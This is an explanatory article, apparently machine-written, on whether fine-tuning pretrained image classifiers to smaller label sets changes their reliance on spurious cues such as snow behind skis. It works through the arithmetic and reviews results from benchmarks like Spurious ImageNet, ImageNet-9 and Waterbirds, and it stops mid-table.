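# Fine-tuning an image classifier to fewer labels: does it remove spurious cues?

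## Pretrained classifiers, label sets and spurious cues

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, called its label set. Developers usually start with a neural network already trained on a large collection of labelled photographs, often ImageNet with its 1,000 classes, and train it further on the labels they need. This second round of training is called fine-tuning, and the new label set is often much smaller than the original.

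*Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) took networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and retrained them to distinguish 15 of those classes, including skis, snorkels, dog sleds and hockey pucks. Skis are thin and fill little of a photograph, and the rest is usually snow, so the original network may well have recognised skis by the snow. This raises the question of whether the network still relies on snow after the other 985 labels are removed.

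After retraining, the network may stop using snow as a cue for "ski", so that editing the snow out of the picture would leave the label as likely as before. It may also keep using snow exactly as it did. Or it may switch to another cue, such as the people standing on the skis, in which case a test for snow would find no effect even though the skis themselves still count for very little. The outcome could differ from class to class, and each outcome can occur to varying degrees. Which outcomes are possible depends on which part of the network the retraining changes.

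### From a picture to a label

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The encoder, which is nearly the whole network, passes the pixels through many layers and ends with a list of numbers, the feature vector. In ResNet-50, a common network that works by sliding small filters across the image, the list has 2,048 entries. Each entry is a feature, and some features respond to things a person can name. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, collected the pictures that drive a given feature highest, together with heatmaps of the responsible regions, and for one feature the heatmap was enough to show that it responded to the ground. For another the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and it took a further step, altering the picture so as to drive the feature higher still, to show that the feature responded to the wires. (They used a network trained to withstand small hostile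 changes to its input, because its features are easier to interpret.)

The head is the last layer. For every class it holds one weight per feature, and it computes the score of a class by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up:

score(ski) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈f₂₀₄₈ + b

where the f's are the features, the w's are the weights for "ski" and b is a constant. Because the score is a plain sum, one can ask how much any part of it contributes, and Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, built a method for finding unwanted cues on exactly that. If some feature responds to snow and its weight for "ski" is large and positive, snow raises the ski score whether or not there are skis in the picture.

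A classifier can rely on a spurious cue because of the weight that connects a feature to a particular class, even if nothing is wrong with the feature itself. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) gives the example of one feature, probably a mountain detector, that contributes to the scores for ski, marmot and alpine ibex, where mountains are only a spurious cue, and also to those for valley and volcano, where mountains are part of what the label means.

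Scores can be any size, even negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. In an example from the chapter *Softmax Regression* of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The ratio between two of these probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores, so chicken would be about 3.3 times as probable as cat whatever the score for dog.

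Training usually measures how wrong the probabilities are with cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The loss is 0.37 if the picture shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog. A gradient step then moves every trainable weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For each class score, that direction is the correct answer (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others) minus the predicted probability. On the chicken picture, the step pushes the chicken score up in proportion to 0.31 (1 − 0.69), the cat score down in proportion to 0.21 and the dog score down in proportion to 0.10. Each weight in the head moves in proportion to this difference times the value of its feature, so if a feature is zero on a picture, its weights don't change. The steps also shrink as the probability of the correct class approaches 1.

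Suppose a photograph of skis on snow has the label "ski". A training step on it increases the "ski" weight of every feature with a positive value, including the features that respond to snow along with any that respond to skis. The loss contains only labels and probabilities, with no term for which part of the picture should count. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that a network learning to sort waterbirds from landbirds is likewise given only pictures and labels, with no account of what makes a bird a waterbird.

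### Three ways to narrow a label set

The easiest way to use fewer labels is to leave the network unchanged and ignore the outputs for unwanted classes. The network still computes 1,000 scores, and the user takes the highest of the 15 that matter. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses this restriction to measure how well a network separates one group of classes when the others are excluded. The features and scores stay the same, and so do the ratios between the remaining probabilities. Dropping dog from the example above raises cat to 0.23 and chicken to 0.77, but chicken is still 3.3 times as probable as cat.

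Removing classes does change which scores are compared, though, and this can hide the effect of a spurious cue. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a picture gets a ski score of 6 with its snow and 3 without it, that one of the 985 discarded classes scores 4, and that the highest-scoring alternative among the 15 remaining classes scores 1. Taking away the snow changes the predicted label with the full list but not with the short one. Snow adds three points in both cases and no weight has changed, yet anybody who looks only at the predicted label would conclude that the network had become less dependent on snow.

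In head-only fine-tuning, the developer replaces the old head with a new one that has 15 outputs, then trains it on the target data (the labelled pictures for the new task) while the encoder stays fixed. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) calls this linear probing. On a ResNet-50, the new head has 15 × 2,048 weights and 15 constants, or 30,735 numbers to learn, a tiny part of the network. Moayeri and colleagues used this method.

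A new head can give the snow features zero weight for "ski", give them more weight than before, or use features that respond to skiers. But it can only reweight the features the encoder computes. If those features don't capture the shape of a ski, no choice of weights will recover it. If one feature responds to both skis and snow, the head cannot use it to detect skis without also responding to snow, unless another feature lets it subtract the snow's contribution.

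Full fine-tuning passes the gradient back through the head into the encoder and updates every layer. Mai and colleagues write the procedure as a search for the encoder and head that together minimize total cross-entropy on the target data, starting from the pretrained values. In principle, any learned response can change, so the encoder may come to respond less to snow, or more, or develop a sharper response to skis. But whatever the old network had learned about snow is present at the first step, and training alters it only as far as that helps lower the loss on the target data. Full fine-tuning can therefore remove a cue, but it won't necessarily do so.

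A vision transformer, the other main type of image network besides the filter-based kind, cuts the picture into patches, and each layer mixes information between them. Attention weights are the numbers that govern the mixing. The encoder computes them afresh for each picture, using only the picture and the encoder's own parameters, so ignoring outputs or training a new head doesn't change the weights for a given picture. Only full fine-tuning, or partial fine-tuning that includes some of the encoder, can change them.

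People often use "attention map" loosely to mean a saliency map, which estimates, after the fact, how much each region of an image contributed to a prediction. GradCAM, a common method, produces saliency maps even for models such as ResNet-50 that have no attention weights. A saliency map depends on the score it explains, and that score depends on the head, so a new head can change an image's saliency map even if every attention weight stays the same.

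### Core features, spurious cues and shortcuts

So far "cue" has meant anything in the picture that might help. A core feature is a property of the labelled object itself, such as the long narrow shape of a ski. A spurious cue is a property that occurs with the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means, such as snow in pictures of skis. A spurious cue becomes a shortcut when a model relies on it. Core features and spurious cues can be identified from the pictures and labels alone, but showing that a cue is a shortcut requires testing the particular model.

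The literature uses these terms more loosely. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that "spurious" and "shortcut" are largely synonyms in practice. Neuhaus and colleagues concede that a proper definition is difficult. They call a bird feeder "correlated" with hummingbirds until a classifier picks up the correlation, "spurious" after that, and "harmful" if a feeder with no bird is enough for the classifier to answer "hummingbird". Their "spurious" feature is roughly a shortcut as defined above.

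In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link, but machine-learning researchers rarely apply that test. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found 12 that framed spuriousness causally. In most of the others, the test was whether a cue was relevant to the task, would hold up on new data, would be used by a human, or could do harm if used.

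Spurious cues also have two origins, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes. Some correlations exist in the world. People ski on snow, for example, so a representative sample of ski photographs will show snow. Others come from how the data was collected, as when all the waterbird pictures in a collection carry one photographer's signature. A better sample would remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with snow, because snow is good evidence for skis in most photographs.

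*Salient ImageNet* used a majority vote to label features as core or spurious for each class. For each pairing of a class with a feature, five paid workers saw a description of the class and a set of images showing what the feature responds to, and judged whether it was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. The feature was core if a majority chose the main object, and spurious if a majority chose either of the other options.

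That works well for snow and skis, but less well for "patio", one of the 15 classes of *Hard ImageNet*. Patios usually come with patio furniture, and Moayeri and colleagues suspect that models may rely on the furniture more than on the patio. A chair is a separate object, so the voting rule counts it as spurious. But an empty paved rectangle behind a house could equally be a courtyard or a parking space, and the table and chairs are much of the reason anybody would call it a patio. An estate agent who wants to find paved areas, furnished or empty, should treat the chairs as spurious, but for somebody looking for places to eat outdoors, the chairs are most of what matters. Bell and Wang argue that, in general, whether a correlation is spurious seldom depends on the data and mostly depends on what the developer or user wants from the model. When a model is narrowed to a new label set, its purpose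 can change too, and a cue may then become spurious or stop being spurious without any change in the pictures or the network.

### Encoding, reliance and attention

Encoding means that the feature vector contains information about a cue, whether or not any prediction depends on it. Reliance is how much the prediction changes when someone changes the cue but not the object. Attention, in the strict sense, is the set of weights a vision transformer uses to mix information between patches.

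A classifier can rely on snow only if its encoder encodes snow, because the head's only input is the feature vector. If editing out the snow changes the scores, it must have changed the features first. But an encoder can encode snow in detail while the head gives those features no weight, and a head that another developer later trains on the same encoder could still use them. Head-only fine-tuning leaves the encoding unchanged and can increase or decrease reliance. Attention is less directly connected to the prediction than encoding or reliance, because a snowy patch can have a large attention weight in one layer and pass on information that later layers discard or that the head multiplies by zero.

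## How the choice of labels makes a cue more or less useful

A new head may rely on a cue more or less than the old one did, depending partly on how well the cue separates the remaining labels. Changing the labels can change how well the cue separates them, even if every photograph stays the same.

### The same cue against different rivals

Let S be the set of labels that a developer keeps, and let p(y | cue) be the probability, under the full label set, that a picture with the cue has label y. The definition of conditional probability gives, for any label y in S,

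p(y | cue, label in S) = p(y and label in S | cue) / p(label in S | cue)

Since y is itself in S, the top of the fraction is simply p(y | cue). The bottom is the probability that the label is any one of those in S, which is a sum:

p(y | cue, label in S) = p(y | cue) / Σ p(y′ | cue), summed over every y′ in S

This assumes that the developer drops whole classes and keeps the pictures of the others as they were.

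Suppose a collection has four equally large classes, and dogs on snow appear in 90% of the dog-sled pictures, 60% of the husky pictures, 60% of the malamute pictures and 5% of the ski pictures (the numbers are invented). For the two breeds, the dog is the labelled object and only the snow is spurious, but the arithmetic is the same. A picture of dogs on snow is a dog-sled picture with probability 90 / (90 + 60 + 60 + 5), or 42%. If dog-sled and ski are the only classes, the probability is 90 / (90 + 5), or 95%.

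We can also measure the cue's usefulness by how accurate a classifier could be using the cue alone. With all four classes, such a classifier does best by answering "dog sled" when there are dogs on snow and "ski" when there aren't. It is then right on 90% of the dog-sled pictures, 95% of the ski pictures and none of the pictures in the other two classes, which averages to 46%.

| Labels kept | Probability of dog sled, given the cue | Best accuracy from the cue alone | Chance |
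|---|---|---|---|
| Dog sled, husky, malamute, ski | 42% | 46% | 25% |
| Dog sled, husky, malamute | 43% | 43% | 33% |
| Dog sled, ski | 95% | 92.5% | 50% |
| Husky, malamute | – | 50% | 50% |

Dropping the two breeds makes the cue nearly sufficient. Dropping ski instead leaves its accuracy ten points above chance, and the cue doesn't help tell husky from malamute. So narrowing the label set can strengthen or weaken the incentive to use a cue, and the number of labels removed doesn't determine which. For instance, the 15 classes of *Hard ImageNet* include both ski and dog sled, so snow should do little to separate those two, though it separates either of them from snorkel.

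Even a yes-or-no classifier has to distinguish its class from everything that counts as "no". *SpurLens* (2025) trained one such classifier for each *Hard ImageNet* class on top of a fixed encoder. Spurious cues still affected the classifiers, but how much varied a lot between classes.

Removing labels doesn't change the relative odds of any two that remain, just as ignoring some softmax outputs doesn't. Dogs on snow favour dog sled over ski by 18 to 1 whether or not the breeds are on the list. But with fewer labels, the cue can remove a larger share of the training loss. With four labels, the cue alone lowers the cross-entropy loss from 1.39 (guessing) to 1.16 at best, leaving most of the loss for other features to reduce. With only dog sled and ski, it lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.26.

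How much a network relies on a cue depends partly on how well the cue predicts the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how strongly a shortcut correlated with the true label and found that networks learned the shortcut more easily when the correlation was stronger. But Hermann and colleagues found that common vision networks can be more sensitive to non-core features than those features' predictive value justifies, and that making a feature more or less available in the image changes how much a network relies on it. So a network could rely on snow more than the formula alone suggests.

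### When the cue has a label of its own

By this formula, discarding labels has a larger effect when one of them names the cue itself. Neuhaus and colleagues found a bird feeder in 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training pictures, and part of one in another 15%. In the 1,000-class version of ImageNet (ImageNet-1k), hummingbird feeders of this kind appear in no other class. In the training data, a picture with a feeder is therefore labeled hummingbird with probability 15 / (15 + 0), or 100%.

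A competing class makes a cue less useful only if the training pictures for that class also contain the cue. ImageNet-1k has a class "bee", and bees visit feeders, but the networks that Neuhaus and colleagues tested still labelled photographs of bees on a feeder as "hummingbird".

ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, includes a class for bird feeders. If every picture in that class shows a feeder, and the class has as many pictures as the hummingbird class, the probability of "hummingbird" given a feeder falls to 15 / (15 + 100), or 13%. Going back to 1,000 labels raises it to 100% again. Similarly, the larger list has labels for both "flag" and "flagpole", while the smaller one has only "flagpole". Training with both labels penalizes a network for confusing a flag with a pole. Without the "flag" label, the network can treat any flag as a sign of a pole with almost no penalty.

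Removing a competing label can also hide an error from the usual test. Jets of water appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so classifiers mislabel many fountains as fireboats, Neuhaus and colleagues report. These errors lower test accuracy when both labels are included. If a developer drops "fountain", the classifier may still label fountains as fireboats, but test accuracy goes up because the new test set contains no fountains.

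### A test on 21,000 and 1,000 labels

Neuhaus and colleagues built a dataset, Spurious ImageNet, that can be used to check some of this. It covers 100 ImageNet classes, each paired with one cue, and has 75 real photographs per class that show the cue without the object, such as flags with no pole or feeders with no hummingbird. They took candidates from OpenImages, a collection of 9 million photographs, and kept a picture only if at least two of four chosen classifiers wrongly gave it the class's label and two people agreed that it showed the cue and not the object.

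A network's score is its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it gives the class a higher probability on a randomly chosen genuine test photograph of the class than on a randomly chosen cue-only photograph. A perfect score is 1, and 0.5 means that the network ranks the two kinds of photograph no better than chance. One ResNet-50 scored 0.279 on "flagpole", which means that it usually gave "flagpole" a higher probability on a photograph of a flag without a pole than on a genuine flagpole photograph.

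The comparison closest to narrowing starts with a vision transformer of medium size, ViT-B, trained on ImageNet-21k. Its mean AUC over the 100 classes was 0.931. After fine-tuning to the 1,000 labels of ImageNet-1k the mean was 0.917, and the same architecture trained on ImageNet-1k alone reached 0.850. Neuhaus and colleagues report all three stages for four other networks, and the last two for a pair of Swin transformers:

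| Network | Trained on ImageNet-1k only | Trained on ImageNet-21k | ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned to 1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.931 | 0.917 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.846 | 0.919 | 0.892 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.929 | 0.893 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.802 | 0.939 | 0.892 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.943 | 0.910 |
| Swin-B | – | 0.808 | 0.877 |
| Swin-L | – | 0.820 | 0.898 |

The paper's full list has 14 networks with scores both before and after fine-tuning. Scores fell for twelve of them, by between 0.013 and 0.047. The scores of the two Swin transformers rose by more than any of the others fell, although the paper's text lists them among the networks that got worse. In the full list, the 21k version of ViT-B has 8-pixel patches and the fine-tuned version has 16-pixel patches, but the text treats them as one model. The score of ViT-L, which has 16-pixel patches in both rows, fell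 by about as much as that of ViT-B, from 0.931 to 0.914.

The effect is small and mostly in the predicted direction. In the five networks with all three scores, fine-tuning to 1,000 labels removed between a sixth and a half of the advantage over training on ImageNet-1k alone. A network that has learned to tell flags from poles seems to keep much of that ability after the label "flag" is removed.

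Even the small fall may overstate the effect of fine-tuning on the networks. The AUC uses the predicted probability of a class, which depends on which other classes are included. Suppose (with invented scores) that a photograph of a flag gets 7 for flag, 5 for flagpole and 1 for everything else, while a photograph of a flagpole gets 3, 4.5 and 1. With all three outputs, the probability of "flagpole" is 12% for the flag picture and 80% for the flagpole picture, so the flagpole picture correctly ranks higher. Without the flag output, the probabilities become 98% and 97%, so the flag picture ranks higher even though no weight has changed. Scoring the 21k networks using only the 1,000 outputs would separate this effect from that of retraining, but Neuhaus and colleagues don't report such a score.

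The gap between the first and last columns is larger, but it may not be due to the 21,000 labels. ImageNet-21k also has many more pictures, and more kinds of picture, and the networks trained on it are better classifiers in general. ViT-B classifies 86.0% of the ImageNet test set correctly with the extra training and 81.1% without it, and in Neuhaus and colleagues' results more accurate networks tend to have higher AUCs anyway.

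Some networks in the same study were trained on many more pictures without a longer list of labels. EfficientNet-B5 rose from 0.829 to 0.924 with semi-supervised training on JFT-300M, a huge collection of pictures. In such training, a network also learns from pictures that nobody has labelled for the task. The gain was as large as the one ImageNet-21k gave most networks. But a ResNet-50 trained on a billion Instagram pictures scored 0.850, against 0.851 for one trained on ImageNet-1k alone. More pictures therefore seem to be enough in some cases but not in others, and the training recipes differ too much between these networks to isolate the effect of the labels.

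Neuhaus and colleagues chose photographs that four classifiers, including an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B, all misclassified. Similar networks may score badly partly because of this selection, which may add to the gap.

Individual classes provide better evidence that the labels matter. On "flagpole", the ViT-B with 21,000 labels did much better than the versions with 1,000, as expected if the separate label for flags matters. Its AUC for that class was still low, so a label for the cue evidently doesn't guarantee that a network separates cue and object well. After fine-tuning to 1,000 labels, "flagpole", "bakery", "wing" and "pole" can have AUCs as low as 0.5.

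A high AUC doesn't prove that a network ignores the spurious cue either, because AUC measures only how the probabilities are ranked. A ConvNeXt-L fine-tuned from ImageNet-21k has an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", where the cue is handwriting, yet it labels more than 70% of the pictures of handwriting "quill". For "puck", the AUC is 0.69 and the network labels every cue-only picture "puck". Neuhaus and colleagues think the network never learned what a puck looks like, because the puck is tiny or out of sight in the photographs, while the players and the edge of the rink fill the frame.

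### Merging labels instead of dropping them

A developer can also shorten a label set by merging classes, for example by replacing a hundred breeds with "dog". This can make a cue more useful. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that grass appears in half the pictures of every breed and in 5% of the pictures of fish. Grass doesn't help a classifier tell a beagle from a terrier. But if the breeds are merged and the only other class is "fish", with an equal number of pictures, a picture with grass has a 91% chance (50 / 55) of being a dog.

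Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, studied networks at both levels. They grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine, including dog, bird, vehicle, insect and fish, to make a dataset called ImageNet-9. They then cut the objects out of the test photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In the Mixed-Same version, the new background comes from another picture of the same class, so a fish still has a background typical of fish. In the Mixed-Rand version, it comes from a picture of a random class. Both versions have rough edges left by cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them, called the BG-gap, measures how much a network depends on having the right background.

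They did compare networks trained on all of ImageNet with networks trained only on pictures of the nine coarse classes. Xiao and colleagues give these figures for ResNet-50:

| ResNet-50 trained on | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-gap | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points | 17.8% |
| Nine coarse classes | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points | 43.6% |

The last column gives accuracy on pictures where a strip of background covers the object. Guessing would score 11% on these. A wider ResNet showed the same pattern, with gaps of 8.7 and 12.6 points.

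The nine-class network benefits more from a matching background, but it's hardly worse at recognising an object on a random one (75.6% against 76.3%). Part of the contrast may also come from the scoring. Xiao and colleagues do not specify how they turn 1,000 outputs into nine, and a network with all 1,000 labels can correctly classify a picture of a valley as "valley". If they counted that as an error, its score on backgrounds would be low for a reason largely unrelated to how it recognises a bird.

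The two networks were also trained separately, one of them on fewer pictures and without the other 630 or so classes, so the comparison doesn't test fine-tuning, which would mean retraining the first network on nine labels. To find out whether the labels were responsible, Xiao and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in an appendix. They took 16 ImageNet classes from each of the nine groups, 144 in all, and trained networks on the same pictures with the labels merged to different degrees, from 144 classes down to nine. The network with 144 labels had a BG-gap of 13.3 points, only 2.3 points smaller than that of the network with nine. It was also somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures.

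The paper's main text mentions no evidence that fine labels explain the difference, while the appendix describes slight improvements. The numbers fit the appendix better. Merging labels while keeping the same pictures increased reliance on backgrounds by only 2.3 points, whereas the BG-gaps of the two ResNet-50s differ by 8.3. The number of pictures didn't explain the rest, because training sets from a quarter to four times the size of ImageNet-9 gave almost the same BG-gap.

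The effect may be so small because splitting "dog" into breeds gives the network a task at which grass is useless, without making grass any less useful for telling dogs from fish. The network has to learn more about dogs, but it has no reason to stop using grass. Adding other classes whose pictures contain grass would directly make grass less useful. Xiao and colleagues didn't test this, but they suggest that pictures from the other ImageNet classes may explain why the fully trained networks depend less on backgrounds.

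Removing the correlation had a far larger effect than changing the labels. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on the nine classes with randomly swapped backgrounds, so that the background carried no information about the label. It scored 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand, while a network trained on the ordinary pictures scored 73.8% and 53.6%. However, the network trained on swapped backgrounds was less accurate on ordinary photographs, scoring 73.2% compared with 86.0%.

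### Later work on the number and fineness of labels

Research on label granularity (how finely a label set divides the pictures) has continued since, but much of it measures something other than reliance on cues. In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025) trained small networks either on two broad classes or on the finer classes within them, and tested both on the broad distinction. They mention that fine labels might prevent shortcuts, since a network that has to tell cats from dogs must learn more than one that only separates animals from vehicles. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) studies the same question theoretically, and describes its nearest earlier work as research showing that networks respond weakly to features with a weak presence in the training data.

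Pirovano and colleagues found no general advantage for fine labels. For animals against vehicles, the network trained on fine labels never did better than one trained on broad labels. For an artificial task that put cats and trucks in one class and dogs and cars in the other, it consistently did better, because the broad task needed the same boundaries as the fine classes. On other tasks, fine labels improved accuracy when data was scarce and reduced it when data was plentiful. These experiments measured accuracy on test pictures like the training pictures, where a shortcut usually helps. A network could gain accuracy in them by using more shortcuts or fewer.

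Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, varied the number of labels much more widely. They divided the same ImageNet pictures into between 2 and 64 broad classes, trained hundreds of networks on them, and compared these with networks trained on the usual 1,000. With as few as eight classes, the features matched activity in the higher visual areas of humans and macaques at least as well as features from 1,000 classes did, and agreed more closely with people's judgements of which objects are alike. But classes based on raw pixel values, which reflect things like brightness and contrast, gave features that matched the brain data less well than an untrained network's.

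This is evidence against the idea that a short list of labels must produce crude features. Such a network may still use snow to recognise skis, since it could group pictures much as people do while relying partly on the backgrounds.

The recent experiment closest to narrowing a label set used object detection, in which a network draws boxes around the things it finds. Wang (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, trained a detector on six grape diseases and ran it on 5,156 photographs of cassava, maize and tomato, where every detection of a grape disease is an error. The detector made 9,176 such errors, 5,379 of them for one class, mosaic virus disease. Wang then removed that class and retrained the detector on the other five.

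After the class was removed, errors for the five remaining diseases rose from 3,797 to 7,056. Botrytis errors rose from 3,537 to 5,350 and downy mildew errors from 215 to 1,225. The removed class had accounted for more than half of all errors, but the total fell by less than a quarter. Removing the class also removed about a tenth of the training pictures, which may have contributed to the increase. Wang could not identify what in the photographs caused the false detections. He first guessed large green areas, but that explanation failed when he tested it. The classifier may have used the same cue for the remaining classes or responded to other cues, and the error counts don't show which.

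## How benchmarks measure reliance on a cue

A test of reliance has to change the cue and leave the object alone. Let f(o, c) be the probability that a network gives to the correct label when the picture contains object o and cue c. If c is snow and c′ is grass, the network's reliance on snow for that picture is

reliance = f(o, c) − f(o, c′)

A result of zero means that swapping the snow for grass makes no difference to the correct label.

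Few collections contain the same pair of skis on snow and on grass. Most benchmarks therefore compare two groups of pictures, a group A with the usual cue and a group B with a different one. Adding and subtracting the same term splits the difference between their averages into two parts:

average of f(o, c) over A − average of f(o, c′) over B
= [average of f(o, c) over A − average of f(o, c′) over A]
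+ [average of f(o, c′) over A − average of f(o, c′) over B]

The first bracket is the average reliance for the objects in A. The second is how much harder the objects in B are to recognise than those in A when both have the same cue. A group comparison measures reliance well only if the second bracket is close to zero. The same holds for accuracy, where f is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

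*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) notes that a strong correlation between a cue and a label in the training data doesn't guarantee that a model relies on the cue, so a test of reliance is still necessary.

### Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a popular benchmark called Waterbirds. They started with an existing collection of bird photographs in which each bird's outline is marked pixel by pixel. They labelled seabirds (such as gulls, puffins and pelicans) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) "waterbird", and every other species "landbird". They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from a second existing collection, using oceans and lakes as water backgrounds and bamboo and broadleaf forests as land backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are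 on water and 95% of landbirds are on land.

Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, give their sizes:

| Group | Training pictures | Share of training set | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,225 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,225 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
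| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

In the test set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds. If the choice of background did not depend on the species, the waterbirds on land are about as hard to recognise as the waterbirds on water, and the second bracket is close to zero within each class.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. For average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set, so waterbirds on land get a weight of 1.2%. A classifier that used only the background would have an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

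A pretrained ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds in the ordinary way scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. It labelled every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so it had fitted these exceptions without learning to classify new ones equally well.

The weighting affects the average a lot. For another ordinarily trained network, *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports an average of 98.1% with the training weights and 88.1% with equal weights. The worst group scored 70.7%.

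Fine-tuning can therefore improve the average and make the worst group worse. In this invented example, the weights are close to those of Waterbirds:

| Group | Weight | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | 94% | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 80% | 70% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 70% | 45% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 88% | 97% |
| **Weighted average** | | **91.9%** | **96.9%** |
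| **Worst group** | | **70%** | **45%** |

The average rises by five points because the two common groups make up 95% of the weight. With equal weights, the average would have fallen from 83% to 78%.

But worst-group accuracy doesn't quite measure reliance either, because it is one group's score rather than a difference between two. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports accuracy on all four groups for CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures paired with text. CLIP correctly classified 99.1% of landbirds on land and 70.1% of waterbirds on land. Changing the background to water raised the waterbird score to 88.3%, so 18.2 of the 29 points between the best and worst groups are associated with the background. The other 10.8 points are the gap between the two classes on their usual backgrounds, so they may have little to do with the cue.

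Fine-tuning an ImageNet network on Waterbirds reduces its labels from 1,000 to two. But the original network has no output for "waterbird" or "landbird", and Sagawa and colleagues report scores only for the fine-tuned networks. The 60.0% therefore shows that the network depends on the background after fine-tuning, but not whether fine-tuning increased or decreased that dependence.

### CelebA, Spawrious and CounterAnimal

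CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, lets researchers test a correlation that was already in the photographs rather than added by editing them. Sagawa and colleagues used hair colour (blond or dark) as the label and recorded gender as the cue. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. A ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 94.8%, but only 41.1% on its worst group, blond men. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, the average rose to 95.8% while the worst group fell to 37.8%, the same pattern as in the invented table. But the test set has only 180 blond men, so the fall reflects just six more misclassified photographs.

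Real photographs also make the second bracket harder to rule out. If the blond men in CelebA tend to have shorter or darker hair than the blond women, their hair is harder to classify for reasons unrelated to gender. Researchers also can't change the gender of a face as cleanly as Sagawa and colleagues replaced a forest with a lake.

Spawrious, a benchmark by Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), consists of dog pictures labeled by breed. In the test pictures, each breed appears on a background that went with a different breed in training, so the background suggests the wrong breed. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) reports that the pictures were made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and gives the example of bulldogs that appear in a desert 97% of the time and on a beach 3% of the time in training, but always on dirt in the test. Spawrious also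 has many-to-many versions, where a group of breeds goes with a group of backgrounds. On the hardest version, no method that Lynch and colleagues tried got an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 above 70% accuracy.

CounterAnimal uses unedited photographs of 45 kinds of animal that have ImageNet labels. According to *SwordBench* (2026), one part shows the animals in their typical habitats and the other shows them against uncommon backgrounds, and CLIP models do significantly worse on the second part. This suggests that reliance on the background also occurs with unedited photographs and in models trained on far more than ImageNet.

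The size of the drop is harder to interpret. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* reports that CounterAnimal's backgrounds were identified from photographs CLIP had misclassified. This could also select photographs that are difficult for other reasons, such as a half-hidden animal. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) makes a similar criticism after examining which image regions CLIP uses, and argues that accuracy does not separate reliance on backgrounds from confusion between similar classes. It introduces COVAR, a dataset with controlled variants of pictures.

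*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) comes closer to narrowing by pairing similar animals from the CounterAnimal photographs, such as ptarmigan and prairie chicken, in two-class tasks. In training, each animal appears in only one setting (for example, ptarmigan only on snow and prairie chickens only on grass), so the background predicts the label perfectly. The test adds photographs of each animal in the other setting. A model that learned the background would fail on those, although confusion between two similar birds could also lower accuracy.

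### Changing the size and position of the object

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, varied the background together with the size and position of the object. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs along rectangular boxes and filled the holes with an image-editing model. They then shrank each object and pasted it in the centre or the top right corner, on its own filled-in background or one from a randomly chosen class. With three sizes, this gives the 12 versions that make up Hard-Spurious-ImageNet.

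Each of the test set's 12 versions has 50 pictures per class, the same number as ImageNet's validation set, so the versions apparently show the same objects. Comparing them therefore fits the definition of reliance more closely than comparing different photographs would.

Fatima and colleagues tested five main networks, all with 1,000 labels. The results for two of them were:

| Network | Share of picture taken up by object | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
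|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 25% | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 14% | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
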